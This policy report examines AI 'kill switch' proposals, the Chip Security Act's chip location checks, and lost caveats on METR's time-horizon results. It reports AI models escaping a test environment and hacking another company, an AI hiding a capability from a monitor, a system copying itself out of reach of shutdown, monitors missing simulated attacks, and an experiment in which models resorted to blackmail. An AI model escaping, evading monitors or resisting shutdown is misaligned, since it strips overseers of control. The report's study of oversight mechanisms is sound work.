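The excerpt does include Knight's argument that the ideas "aren't entirely theoretical". Knight's evidence is that Nvidia's AI chips already contain secure cryptographic modules, and that two organisations had used an Intel processor to demonstrate a way to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model. That falls short of a licence on an AI chip that a hostile owner cannot remove. The research institute cut caveats that the journalist had kept.

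In March 2024 Castro turned the label into an argument against the proposals. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, Castro criticised the CNAS report and RAND's working paper in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject "Kill Switches" For AI*. The piece accurately describes RAND's two mechanisms, offline licensing and a "fixed set". A fixed set would let a chip communicate at full speed only with a preapproved group of other chips, so that nobody could combine many small exports into a supercomputer. Castro also keeps RAND's condition that both mechanisms would complement export controls, not replace them.

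Every chip in a fixed set keeps working. Castro calls the fixed set narrower and much less controversial than licensing, but the article still discusses it under the "kill switch" title. The article also omits how ready the mechanisms are and how much hardening they need, so a reader would assume that they work.

That omission weakens Castro's case. A licence that well-funded smugglers could defeat would inconvenience honest customers without stopping the smugglers, which is a good reason to reject it. Castro instead argues that the licence would damage trust, because foreign customers would know that Washington could cut off their computing. Americans, Castro adds, would be outraged if another government built the same power into products sold in the United States. This objection holds even if the technology works perfectly, which may be why Castro saw no need to discuss whether it does.

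Nvidia applied the label more widely in its August 2025 blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which groups kill switches with backdoors and spyware. A backdoor gives an outsider secret access, a kill switch stops the device, and spyware reports on its user. The post's main historical example is the Clipper chip, which was a backdoor rather than a kill switch.

The post defines its target as controls that can disable chips remotely "without user knowledge and consent". The operating licences in the 2024 reports wouldn't have to be secret. In the version by Petrie, who calls it an "off-switch", the request for a new licence usually goes through the chip's owner, who would almost certainly notice it. Consent is less clear, because a buyer with no other supplier may have little choice. The Chip Security Act's location checks wouldn't disable any chips, but someone who had read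 only the title of Nvidia's post might well count them as spyware.

One of Nvidia's objections applies to almost any version. A control built into every chip creates a single point of failure, so an attacker who could refuse or forge licences could do enormous damage. Sastry and colleagues share this worry and conclude that remote enforcement may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high. Nvidia concludes that such controls are "always a bad idea". The company sells the chips and would have to build the controls, so it has an interest in rejecting them in every case.

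### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, used the label in the title of a bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill concerns AI models and would not require changes to any chip. Its long title refers to "shutting down certain technology" and doesn't mention a switch.

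The text that Lieu's office posted applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have 90 days to write rules for these companies. Each company would need the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down.

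In an emergency, the process would have several steps:

1. DHS determines, after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred.
2. DHS orders the company to take action in proportion to the incident.
3. The company carries out the order, preserves the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its operating records, and notifies users as far as it can.
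4. DHS verifies the result by an audit, an inspection or some other forensic review.

A company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime. Ignoring an order could cost it up to $20 million a day. The bill has milder measures than its title suggests. Companies might slow a model down, disable one of its capabilities, or move whatever depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version.

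The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), includes these milder measures but describes them more firmly than the bill does. It says the act would "establish" a graduated response framework, whereas the bill tells DHS to consider requiring one. The bill separately requires emergency orders to be proportionate.

The release also changes the trigger. It describes a power to slow or shut down an AI system that "can cause catastrophic harm". This makes the power look broader in one way, because under the bill a capacity for harm isn't enough and DHS has to find that an incident has already happened. It also makes the power look narrower in another way, because the incident need not be a catastrophe. An AI system that hid one of its capabilities from a monitoring mechanism would qualify, even if nobody was hurt.

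The summary of Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* repeats the release's version of the trigger, referring to systems "deemed capable" of such harm. The headline also wrongly describes DHS as operating the switch. DHS would give an order, and the company would carry it out. The difference matters if the company is slow, disagrees, or has lost control of the system.

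The release's most doubtful claim is that the bill "addresses the problems caused by" two recent incidents. In the first, OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying this happened "during an internal evaluation". The bill counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", but neither the release nor Roll Call mentions this exclusion.

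A lawyer for DHS could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment, and that the test was no longer controlled once the models got out. That argument might succeed, but one of the models was unreleased, and the bill covers companies that make the technology available to others. Roll Call reports that the federal cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers, but the posted text lets the agency revise only the definitions for companies and models, not the definition of a covered incident. The agency therefore couldn't remove the testing exclusion on its own.

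In the second incident, the Commerce Department restricted access to two Anthropic models in June after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on one of them. The bill's list of covered incidents doesn't mention weak safeguards, so DHS would have to argue that a model whose safeguards had failed was pursuing a goal its developer never intended.

So a legislator who supported the bill because of these two incidents might find that it gave DHS no clear power to issue an order in either. The requirement to maintain a shutdown capability would still apply to the companies' released models, and the sponsors may have had that in mind. The release doesn't separate that requirement from the power to issue orders.

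Critics left out conditions too. The headline of a Washington Examiner opinion piece from the same month, *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), counters one unqualified claim with another. The piece also describes the bill as an effort to make companies "embed" a kill switch in their AI systems, wording that fits a switch built into a chip or a model better than a requirement that companies be able to turn off their own services.

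### What else the label covers

The June order against Anthropic was also called a kill switch. The Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an essay by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, "A Kill Switch for Frontier AI". Commerce had told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality at scale, so it suspended access for everyone, and the department lifted the restrictions later the same month. The "switch" here was a legal power, and Rozenshtein objects that no coherent legal framework governs its use, a problem that better engineering of an off-switch would not solve.

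Interest rose again in September, when an Anthropic researcher resigned over the risk of human extinction and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, suggested mandatory kill switches. Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government had rejected calls for one. The headline doesn't specify whether the rejected switch would have stopped chips, models or data centres.

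Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, also from September, describes several of these mechanisms. It says early on that there is no actual red button. OpenAI has an AI monitor that alerts staff when an agent (an AI system that takes actions by itself) seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, has a product called Agent Kill Switch, which can halt anything from a single request to a customer's whole account and blocks the credentials an agent needs.

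Axios reports that Anthropic's monitoring caught 50% of malicious behaviour, then qualifies the figure. Of 40 simulated attacks, the monitor missed 20 in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. It must have caught the other 12 between one and nine times each, so its average success rate on a single trial was between 23% and 47%. An automatic shutdown that relied on this monitor would miss most of these attacks, though Anthropic had designed them for the test.

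The Axios article ends with CNAS's 2024 chip proposal, under the heading "The proposed ultimate kill switch". The item is about 90 words long and mentions that existing versions would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get around them, and that countries would have to coordinate. CNAS's own summary and press release of December 2024 omit the hardening caveat, although both had room for it.

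However, the caveat has a different meaning in Axios. CNAS was writing about export controls, and the sophisticated attackers were people with money and physical access to the chips. Axios keeps the need for hardening but omits this threat model. It presents the licence as a way to deprive a rogue AI of computing power, and concludes that it won't be easy to build an off-switch "that AI can't defeat", so readers would naturally take the AI to be the attacker.

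Hall interviewed several specialists for the *Scientific American* article *What even is an AI kill switch?*. Their answers seem to conflict because they have different things in mind to switch off. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, calls a local cutoff "technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable, but thinks that stopping an AI system everywhere at once would be almost impossible. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests a chip that stops unless an authorised message arrives every minute. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School prefers to think of a set of actions that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, and says these are useless if a company hasn't decided in advance when to take them.

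Vermeer adds that companies have little incentive to use a switch, even one they could easily build, because they lose money and customers in a shutdown. This caveat about dependencies is easy to miss in a debate about hardware.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the US could swiftly and lawfully cut off the electricity to an AI system. Officials would first have to find where the system was running. On-site backup power could then keep it running, as happened at data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events. Colgan and colleagues think a court order is more realistic if a company won't act voluntarily, and they criticise current proposals for concentrating on who decides and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

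In the table, the ratings for chips and for the start switch come from the 2026 survey by Ansari.

| Mechanism | Who acts | What stops | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown of a hosted model, as in the AI Kill Switch Act | The developer, by choice or on a DHS order | A model on servers that the developer controls | Technically simple; the bill was still in committee in mid-September 2026 |
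| Export-control order | The Commerce Department orders, the developer complies | Access to particular models | Used in June 2026 and lifted that month |
| OpenAI's emergency brake | Staff, after an alert from an AI monitor | An agent's activity | In use; fully automatic shutdown is still a goal |
| MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch | An operator | A request, session, agent or account | An existing product |
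| Operating licence on a chip | A regulator or chipmaker refuses renewal | Work on that chip, wherever it is | Requires R&D, especially against an owner who attacks the chip |
| Start switch | Any party with a veto | A training run, before it begins | Speculative |
| Power cut | Officials or a court | Everything in a data centre | No fast legal route in the US; backup power may defeat it |

The table includes the start switch because some retellings of the compute paper merged it with the others. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (*Lawfare*, 2026), Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier warn that lawmakers who want kill switches haven't made clear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The answers to the first two questions differ in almost every row of the table, and the third remains open even for the mechanisms that already work.

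### The case for the label

People who use the term can defend it on three grounds: it's short, it's accurate for some of the designs, and voters understand it.

The need for a shorter name is hard to dispute. The heading of the bill's main provision begins "Shutdown-capability standard and graduated deployment-corrections framework", which is too long for a newspaper headline. Legislators also need a name that their colleagues will remember.

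Whether the label is accurate depends on the mechanism. In November 2026, Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wrote *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers. It defines a kill switch as a means to "rapidly shut down" processes that seem to be contributing to harm, and notes that refineries and chemical plants have long used such systems. MuleSoft's product fits this definition, and so does a developer's ability to turn off its own hosted model.

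The "kill switch" label fits an operating licence only if the licence expires quickly, and the 2024 proposals were mostly about licences that expire slowly. A chip with a month's licence could keep working for up to a month after a regulator decided to stop it, which is reasonable for enforcing export controls but useless in an emergency. Nitzberg's chip would stop within a minute, but a brief network failure could also halt a law-abiding customer's work.

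Voters' understanding is the weakest of the three grounds. Lieu's press release cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring "this exact kind of guaranteed shutdown capability", but it doesn't give the wording of the question. The bill can require a company to maintain the capability but can't guarantee that it will work on a system that has copied itself elsewhere, so support for a guaranteed shutdown is weak evidence of support for the bill.

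The comments under Slashdot's 2024 story are a small, unscientific sample of how readers understood the phrase "kill switch". Many commenters argued about Skynet, the rogue AI in the *Terminator* films, and whether a machine would learn to disable its own switch. One suggested cutting the power. Another replied that Americans don't control the power in China, and that the paper wasn't describing kill switches but something closer to digital rights management, the technology that stops people from copying films. That reader understood the licence proposal better than the headline writers did. Most of the others were discussing a different mechanism, even though people who comment on a technology site probably know more about chips than the average voter.

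A few extra words would remove much of the confusion. With "chip kill switch" or "model kill switch," readers would at least know what would stop. Roll Call used "kill switch" in a headline but added a 14-word second line explaining that DHS could order a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies. From that line, readers can learn who decides, who acts, what stops and that the power is conditional.

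## The claim that chip location verification already works

Since May 2025, supporters of the Chip Security Act have argued that the technology to verify an AI chip's location already exists. The chip industry says the act's requirements may be infeasible. Both sides have evidence, partly because people use "feasible" in at least three senses. A method is demonstrable if someone has made it work on a real chip. It is deployable if companies could run it on all exported chips by a deadline and at an acceptable cost. It is secure if it still gives the right answer when the chip's owner tries to falsify the location. A successful demonstration doesn't settle whether a method is deployable or secure.

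### How a signal's travel time limits a chip's location

Most supporters have a timing method in mind, which they call ping-based or delay-based location verification. GPS is more precise, but its signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre and are too easy to fake, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The timing check has four steps:

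1. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge (a number nobody could have predicted) and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and sends back the reply.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature, which shows that the right chip answered and that it answered after receiving the challenge.
4. The server halves the round-trip time and multiplies it by the speed of the signal. The result is the greatest distance the chip could be from the server.

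Suppose the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, or 5 milliseconds each way. Light in a vacuum covers about 300 km per millisecond, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. A busy network or a slow chip delays the reply and raises the limit. With several landmarks, the chip must be where their circles overlap.

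IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a technical paper from 2024, works through an example using real network measurements and a landmark in Osaka. A signal from a data centre in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds one way, so at fibre speed the chip is within 933 km of the landmark and can't plausibly be in China. A signal from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, which only places the chip within 4,848 km, an area that includes both Shanghai and all of Japan. The slow reply therefore shows that the owner hasn't proved the chip is outside China, not that anyone smuggled it.

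The Tokyo result also depends on which speed the regulator uses. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the same 4.665 milliseconds gives a limit of about 1,400 km from Osaka, which is just far enough to include Shanghai. The vacuum speed is the safer choice, because no signal can exceed it. But after some experiments with real network delays, IAPS thought that using it might cause chips in permitted places to fail the check more than half the time.

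A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai and about 349 milliseconds between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is roughly nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is.

### Keys, landmarks and firmware

The method works only under several conditions. The chip's signing key has to stay secret, because the signature is the only evidence that the right chip answered. Enough landmarks have to be near where companies use the chips, and the landmarks' operators have to keep them secure. The chip designer has to write a firmware update, and owners have to install it. A register of where each chip is supposed to be would make the results much more useful, and somebody has to investigate suspicious results. AI Frontiers calls the Bureau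 of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, "sorely underfunded" for that work.

The chips already contain most of the necessary parts. IAPS expects security modules in existing Nvidia and AMD chips could probably do the signing after a firmware update. Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, told AI Frontiers he didn't think the update would be much work for Nvidia.

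Estimates of the cost have gone up. In 2024, IAPS thought that a few dozen landmarks at most would be enough to show that chips were outside restricted countries, and that the scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, though this may be for a more ambitious network. Even the higher figure is small compared with the $1 billion of Nvidia chips that, according to the *Financial Times*, reached China in three months. Transformer also gives the old figure of under $1 million as the cost of the firmware update alone, but IAPS meant it to include the landmarks and their upkeep.

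### What engineers have shown so far

Supporters are right that the method can be demonstrated. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that backs the bill, reports in its explainer *The Chip Security Act* (2025) that a small team of software engineers ran ping-based checks on an Nvidia H100 after a few weeks' work with off-the-shelf software. The team used Google's cloud servers as landmarks, so a national scheme might be able to rent its landmarks too.

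Google also tracks the AI chips in its own data centres, according to two people with direct knowledge cited in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). This is evidence that a company can track chips on a large scale, but Google controls the chips and the buildings and has no motive to deceive itself. Nobody has yet run a compulsory tracking scheme for exported chips, some of whose owners are smugglers.

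IAPS is fairly pessimistic about security in that setting but still recommends the method. It expects an imperfect version to deter companies that are very afraid of discovery, and probably also better-funded ones that want to avoid it. Against a state that doesn't care about discovery, the method would raise costs and catch an occasional mistake. IAPS compares it to a spam filter, which is useful even though some spam gets through. However, IAPS also writes that "motivated and sophisticated adversaries" can probably circumvent the checks. Proving that a chip is outside China is easier than finding its exact location, and IAPS considers that narrower check harder to manipulate.

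Those limits are in the body of the paper and in a longer summary near the front, but not in the one-page executive summary. The executive summary's main finding is that software checks seem "both feasible and relatively cheap" to implement in the near future, and it includes a warning that timing is much less precise than GPS. The web summary of IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* repeats the main finding but drops the warning. Both short versions mention "obstacles and requirements for creating a secure version", which at most implies the caveat about adversaries.

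A short summary can include the limits of a finding. The executive summary of CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, states in one bold-faced passage that the checks would produce leads for investigators at a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and that they have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. CSET advises regulators who pursue the idea to let companies choose their own methods at first. After a period of testing, BIS would decide whether to make any one method compulsory.

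### From "not in broad use" to "proven technology"

Reuters broke the story of the planned legislation on 5 May 2025 and kept an important caveat, reporting that the technology already existed "though it has not been put into broad use". Representative Bill Foster, who designed computer chips as a physicist, called the technology readily available, and independent experts agreed. Tim Fist, director of emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said the checks would show only which country a chip was probably in. That would let investigators separate chips that were very likely not smuggled from those worth a closer look.

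Representative John Moolenaar gave Reuters a shorter version of the claim, saying "the technology to do it already exists". The opening paragraph of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* is closer to Moolenaar's version than to Reuters' own sentence. It refers to "existing and readily available technology" and mentions Google, but does not mention that the technology is not broadly used. The Decoder's *Lawmakers in the US support mandatory tracking of AI chip exports* attributes the claim to Foster and adds "in many cases", which makes it weaker than what Foster told Reuters.

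Some advocates kept the caveats. In a July 2025 explainer, the Foundation for American Innovation wrote that low-cost mechanisms "already exist" and had been in commercial use for years. But it conceded that software checks are less robust than tamper-proof hardware, which would probably need significant further research. A legislator could learn from the explainer that the method can be demonstrated but is only partly secure.

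The explainer is less careful about precision. It gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles and concludes that the checks would be nearly perfect at identifying the country. But that median means half the estimates are off by more than about 60 miles (100 km), which is roughly the distance between Gdansk in Poland and Kaliningrad in Russia, one of IAPS's examples of a difficult border.

The least qualified claims come from CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety. Its fact sheet *The Chip Security Act* states that Nvidia has called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". AI Frontiers reports more narrowly that Nvidia acknowledged it could develop a system to send "limited telemetry" including a chip's location. Telemetry is data that a chip reports about itself. Verification requires that someone else can check the report, and IAPS treats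 self-reported locations as a separate and less secure category. Nvidia may have thought it could also develop verification, but the words that AI Frontiers quotes don't establish that.

CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* goes further. It says Nvidia "agrees it can implement" the checks, calls location verification "Proven Technology" in a heading, and describes the ping-based method as "secure and widely deployed". CAIS Action Fund may have been thinking of the method's components, since cloud companies widely use remote attestation and measure network delays. But the combination was not in wide use on AI chips, and the page doesn't mention the determined owners who worried IAPS.

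Trade associations wanted the technology validated "at a global deployment scale" before the act took effect. CAIS Action Fund has a good reply, which is that nobody can do that without deploying it. But a trial on a few thousand exported chips would avoid this problem, and CSET's proposed testing period would be a larger version of such a trial. Both are options between a worldwide requirement now and an endless study.

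### The bill's changing text

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced on 8 May, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported advanced chips. A July draft of the House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) extended the deadline to a year and treated on-site audits and company certifications as security mechanisms. Representative Bill Huizenga then proposed adding the act to the annual defence bill in two House amendments, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) and *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

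| Text | Deadline | What the chips need | Kill switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, 8 May 2025 | 180 days | Mechanisms that implement location verification | No clause, but a study of ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips |
| House draft, 15 July 2025 | One year | Location verification, with audits and certifications among the options | No instruction to require one |
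| Defence bill draft, 29 August 2025 | One year | A mechanism that permits location verification | Same clause; the study is gone |
| Defence bill amendment, 28 June 2026 | One year, after a report to Congress at 210 days and proposed rules at 270 | A mechanism for reliably verifying whether someone has illegally diverted the chip | Same clause |

The longer deadline answers a real objection, but that objection wasn't about timing checks. According to Transformer, some critics called the 180 days unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design typically take two or three years, while IAPS thought that turning on features already in the chips might take as little as six months. Both estimates could be right, because one is for new hardware and the other is for software. The act's later versions don't direct Commerce to require new hardware for location checks. Avellar's IAPS guide, *Near-Term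 Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, also uses about a year as the cutoff for near-term methods.

Cotton's bill required from the start that techniques be "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law, so the condition wasn't a later concession to industry. None of the four versions defines "feasible". If it means demonstrable, the H100 prototype is probably enough. If it means deployable, Commerce would have to consider costs and installation around the world. If it means secure, Commerce might find that no software method qualifies.

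The June 2026 text separates these questions better than the earlier versions. Commerce would first have to recommend technically feasible, cost-effective mechanisms that would "effectively detect diversion and smuggling." But the first requirement is due within one year, while a detailed assessment of how easily owners could tamper with the mechanisms is due within two. Companies might therefore have to install the checks a year before Congress learns how secure they are.

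Some supporters' accounts mention only part of what the act allows. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) posted a summary on 25 March saying that chipmakers must implement "technical security measures" to detect and prevent smuggling. That fits the original bill reasonably well, but the next day the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 for a replacement that included audits among its options (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). Someone who relied on the summary would expect every covered chip to have a technical check.

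CAIS Action Fund's fact sheet omits a different provision, found in all four texts, that lets Commerce verify where exported chips are and keep a record of each one's location and current user. The fact sheet says that location data stays with companies unless there is a problem to report. Commerce might use the provision sparingly, but a foreign customer worried about surveillance would want to know that it exists.

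### Whether the act bans kill switches

CAIS Action Fund's fact sheet claims that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause it quotes as support only prevents the act from being read as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would limit what a chip can do outside permitted places. The act therefore doesn't order Commerce to require a kill switch, but it also doesn't forbid Commerce from requiring one under another law or stop a company from building one.

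The difference matters most to the foreign buyers whom supporters want to reassure, because a ban would protect them if a later secretary of commerce changed policy, and this clause protects them much less. The fact sheet is right that the timing check itself can't switch off a chip. A chip that answers pings keeps running wherever it is, unless somebody adds a separate control.

Critics made the opposite mistake about the Senate bill. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy quoted the provision for a study of ways to modify illicitly acquired chips and concluded that, "in effect", US manufacturers would install a kill switch. That conclusion skipped at least two steps, because Commerce would first have had to examine the methods and then decide that one was appropriate. The worry was still reasonable, since the bill would then have required Commerce to impose that method within two years of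 finishing the assessment. Two sentences later, the Center wrote more accurately that policymakers "could choose" to require kill switches.

Opponents accuse the act of calling for kill switches. Three days after the July House draft, the Foundation for American Innovation replied that the act "does nothing of the kind." The reply is accurate about what the act would require, but it omits that the Senate bill called for a study of something close to a kill switch, which critics could find for themselves.

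### "New, untested, and potentially infeasible"

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the act's chip-tracking mandates "untested" and "potentially infeasible". Those words deserve the same scrutiny as "proven technology". A legal mandate for AI chips would be new, but researchers had been using network delays to locate computers and data for years. The H100 demonstration tested the basic method, so "untested" is accurate only for a compulsory scheme with hostile owners. "Potentially infeasible" could refer to cost, the deadline or security. A legislator would need to know which, because a longer deadline wouldn't help if smugglers can defeat the method.

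Another critical article, Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, drops the "potentially" and says real-time tracking is "simply not feasible at scale". The act doesn't require real-time tracking, and under the later versions a periodic audit can be enough. The article's supporting argument is mostly that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it or for what. A chip in Singapore might be serving a US company's cloud customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

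That is a strong objection to relying on location alone, but it's about how useful the checks are, not whether they are feasible, since a perfectly accurate system would have the same problem. CAIS Action Fund presents this limit as an advantage for privacy, writing that the act "verifies where chips are, not what they compute". Both descriptions are correct, but a legislator who wants to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad will need other rules too.

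Foster's account of private talks with Nvidia, which *MIT Technology Review* published on 12 November 2026, seems to contradict the industry association. As Newsroom America retells it, Foster said that Nvidia's representatives responded to the measures with "yeah, of course we can do this". Both claims could be true if the engineers meant that they could build the feature and the association meant that a worldwide mandate might fail. Foster is also a sponsor recalling a conversation that wasn't in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed it. The account is further evidence that the checks can be demonstrated and perhaps deployed, but it provides no evidence about whether they are secure.

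Foster plans a stricter bill in the new year that would require an advanced chip to have a valid licence before it could connect. In May 2025, Foster wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, which Reuters described as technologically more complex than checking locations. Nvidia's reported "of course" was about the Chip Security Act, so it isn't evidence that the company could easily add operating licences.

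### Nvidia's own requirement and the defence bill

Nvidia will require neoclouds outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software. In its announcement of 30 November 2026, the company describes the software as a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. The software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, which is good evidence that some form of location checking can be deployed.

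Nvidia's tool is weaker evidence about smuggling. Nvidia describes customers using it to verify their own chips, and wouldn't elaborate for Reuters on whether the technology could prevent smuggling. Erich Grunewald, an IAPS researcher, told Transformer that smuggled chips usually pass through a shell company or distributor in a third country. Such a firm may not rent out chips, so the new requirement might not apply to it.

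For scale, CAIS Action Fund repeats an estimate that smugglers got 140,000 chips into China in 2024, more than the 100,000 that Nvidia gives as its minimum for Fleet Intelligence. That estimate has also lost a caveat. AI Frontiers, citing a slightly lower early CNAS figure, said the real number could be anywhere from tens of thousands to a million, depending on the assumptions.

Within a day, one news summary had omitted the limit to specialised cloud companies. The page description of Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *Nvidia Unveils New Security, Export Control Measures* (2026), which carries the keyword "ai-assisted", says Nvidia is "requiring overseas clients to use chip-tracking tools". A legislator who read only that line might think Nvidia had voluntarily done most of what the act would require.

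The act was not yet law in early December. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026), and negotiators were working on a final text. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chair, backed a group of chip bills for the package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cited Politico.

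Scott's committee received Cotton's bill in May 2025. The bill as introduced includes the 180-day deadline and the study of modifying smuggled chips, but has no clause about kill switches. The June 2026 amendment differs on all three points, so a briefing on "the Chip Security Act" has to give the date of the text it describes.

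## Test results about AI models in briefings and news

Caveats also disappear from findings about AI models. Most on-chip mechanisms are proposals, so their caveats are about what would happen if somebody built them. With AI models, the caveats are about tests researchers have already run, including what they tested, on which models, how many times and in what setting. Three such findings reached policymakers: a measure of how long a task AI models can complete, an experiment in which models resorted to blackmail, and a study that found no effect of chatbots on planning a biological attack.

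### How METR measures the length of a task

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a widely shared chart of AI models' "time horizons". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The figure measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish them much faster than people do.

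The original version used 170 tasks. One of the easiest is to pick out a certain type of file from four names, which takes a person three seconds, and one of the harder ones is to speed up a trading program, which takes eight hours. Skilled programmers attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers averaged the times of those who succeeded. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its results:

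probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and turns zero into 50%, so a model's average success rate is 50% on tasks whose human time equals its horizon. But results vary between tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

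OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter, which would put o3's between 18 and 28 minutes.

Kwa and colleagues note that their tasks are self-contained pieces of software and research work that a computer can score, and that models did worse on "messier" ones. They also note that human completion times depend on who does the task. On a small set of METR's own coding problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. They therefore make the forecast in their abstract conditional: "if these results generalize to real-world software tasks", AI systems will be able to automate many tasks that take a person a month within five years.

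### Where the 50% went

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post announcing the research, opens with a summary paragraph predicting that in under five years AI agents will independently complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. Readers can tell that this is an extrapolation about software, but the paragraph has no explicit "if" and omits the success rate. Without that rate, they can't tell that a model gets credit for a given length of task when it fails half the time.

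In a submission to the US government on its AI Action Plan, METR summarised the first factor to plan around as AI systems "rapidly improving at carrying out tasks independently over long time horizons". An official would probably picture a system working unattended for hours, which is the first misreading that METR now corrects in its FAQ. *The Rapid Rise of Autonomous AI*, a brief from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, names the 50% measure but puts the key result under the heading "AI Autonomy is Doubling Fast", which relabels a measure of task difficulty as a measure of autonomy.

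The White House cited the trend in January 2026, in the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, which compares AI with the Industrial Revolution. As AI News retells it, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete "has doubled every seven months for six years". That version leaves out the success rate and any mention of software. METR's own summary had already left out the success rate, so a White House economist working from it would have had to read the paper to find it.

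The measure also reached Washington indirectly, as one of the inputs to AI 2027, a forecast of very rapid AI progress. According to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, the forecast's audience included the US vice president. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the critic Marcus blames social media posts, not the researchers, for extending a result about software to tasks in general. He is right about the paper but a little generous to METR, whose submission to the government made the same generalization in its first point.

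Other short documents kept the definition. A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) explains the 50% rate directly under its data and says that the confidence intervals are missing. Fox's explainer on what the chart means for policy, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, shows the 80% version too and warns that the latest number is noisy.

### How wide the error bars are

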